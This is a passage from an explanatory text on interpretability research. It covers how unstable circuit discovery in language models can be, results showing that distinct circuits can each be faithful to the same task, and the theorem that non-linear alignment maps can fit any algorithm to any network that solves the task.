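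$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits with 100 edges each, 60 of them shared, have a Jaccard index of 60/140, or 0.43. The circuits EAP-IG found varied considerably between samples from the same source. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a preprint, presents a modified method with more stable results and about the same faithfulness. It also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so a search over mixed templates may be looking for one circuit where there are several.

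One response is to require stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026), another preprint, keeps a component only if its estimated probability of inclusion exceeds a threshold. For circuits in image classifiers, the average overlap between runs was 0.973. This figure is not independent evidence that the circuits are right, because the rule itself produces most of the stability, and a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would have an overlap of 1.

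*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers were consistent, but those for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so they explain little about any particular task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent.

Unstable circuits may also be less of a problem than they seem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied a task in which the model repeats a token that followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different edges, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules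 that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

Only tests that kept the selected edges and no others showed how interchangeable the circuits were. Keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component, as many studies do, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preprint on one task in GPT-2 small, reaches a different conclusion. It varied choices such as the ablation, metric and prompts within the range a careful researcher might use. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. But they also differed in function, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two studies may not conflict, because changing token frequency leaves the task the same, while changing the ablation partly redefines it, as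 Miller and colleagues argued.

There is also theoretical reason to expect several circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. A large model has so many subsets of edges that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same output. If the model scores its answer well above the alternatives, this small difference in output does not change the answer.

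By this argument, rival circuits should be easier to find when the model is confident. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pre-trained language models and found the reverse, with rival circuits common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. Both results can be correct, because the proof covers circuits anywhere in the model and the experiment covered only small groups of neurons. Both papers are preprints.

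Separately trained networks can also differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), also a preprint, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. It then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries this information, counting a set only if swapping its activations had the expected effect more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. A correct extraction would still give the same two-state automaton for all 30.

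### When any algorithm fits any network

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often transform a hidden vector $h$ before they swap part of it. An *alignment map* $\phi$ gives $h$ new coordinates. Researchers assign some of these coordinates to the variable, replace them with their values on another input, and transform the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)_{\text{rest}},\; \phi(h_{\text{other}})_{\text{variable}}\big)$$

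They train $\phi$ to make the network respond to such swaps as the algorithm predicts, and usually allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
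- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some hidden vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, the hidden vector identifies the input, so a complex enough map can calculate the algorithm's variable from that vector and write the result into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can produce a hidden vector that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the perfect score is not evidence of how the network computes its answer. Kolen had raised a similar objection to automata, whose complexity can depend on how the observer divides up the states.

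The assumptions are plausible but not certain. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding error. They acknowledge that the third can fail.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. The algorithm being tested determines the order of the names in an indirect-object sentence, then uses that order to choose the answer. With a complex non-linear map, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% on the interchange test. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

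However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that were not in its training data, the score was low. The map had apparently learned particular names. It still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the theorem, and some evidence supports doing so. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pre-trained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the network encodes the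 variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed way to do so.

Linear maps can also produce misleading scores. Some that Sutter and colleagues trained scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves. The preprint *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps join unrelated features into a pathway that behaves like the hypothesised variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

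To check whether a high score comes from the map rather than the network, a researcher can train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and test both maps on names not used to train either. If the untrained copy scores as well, the score comes from the map.
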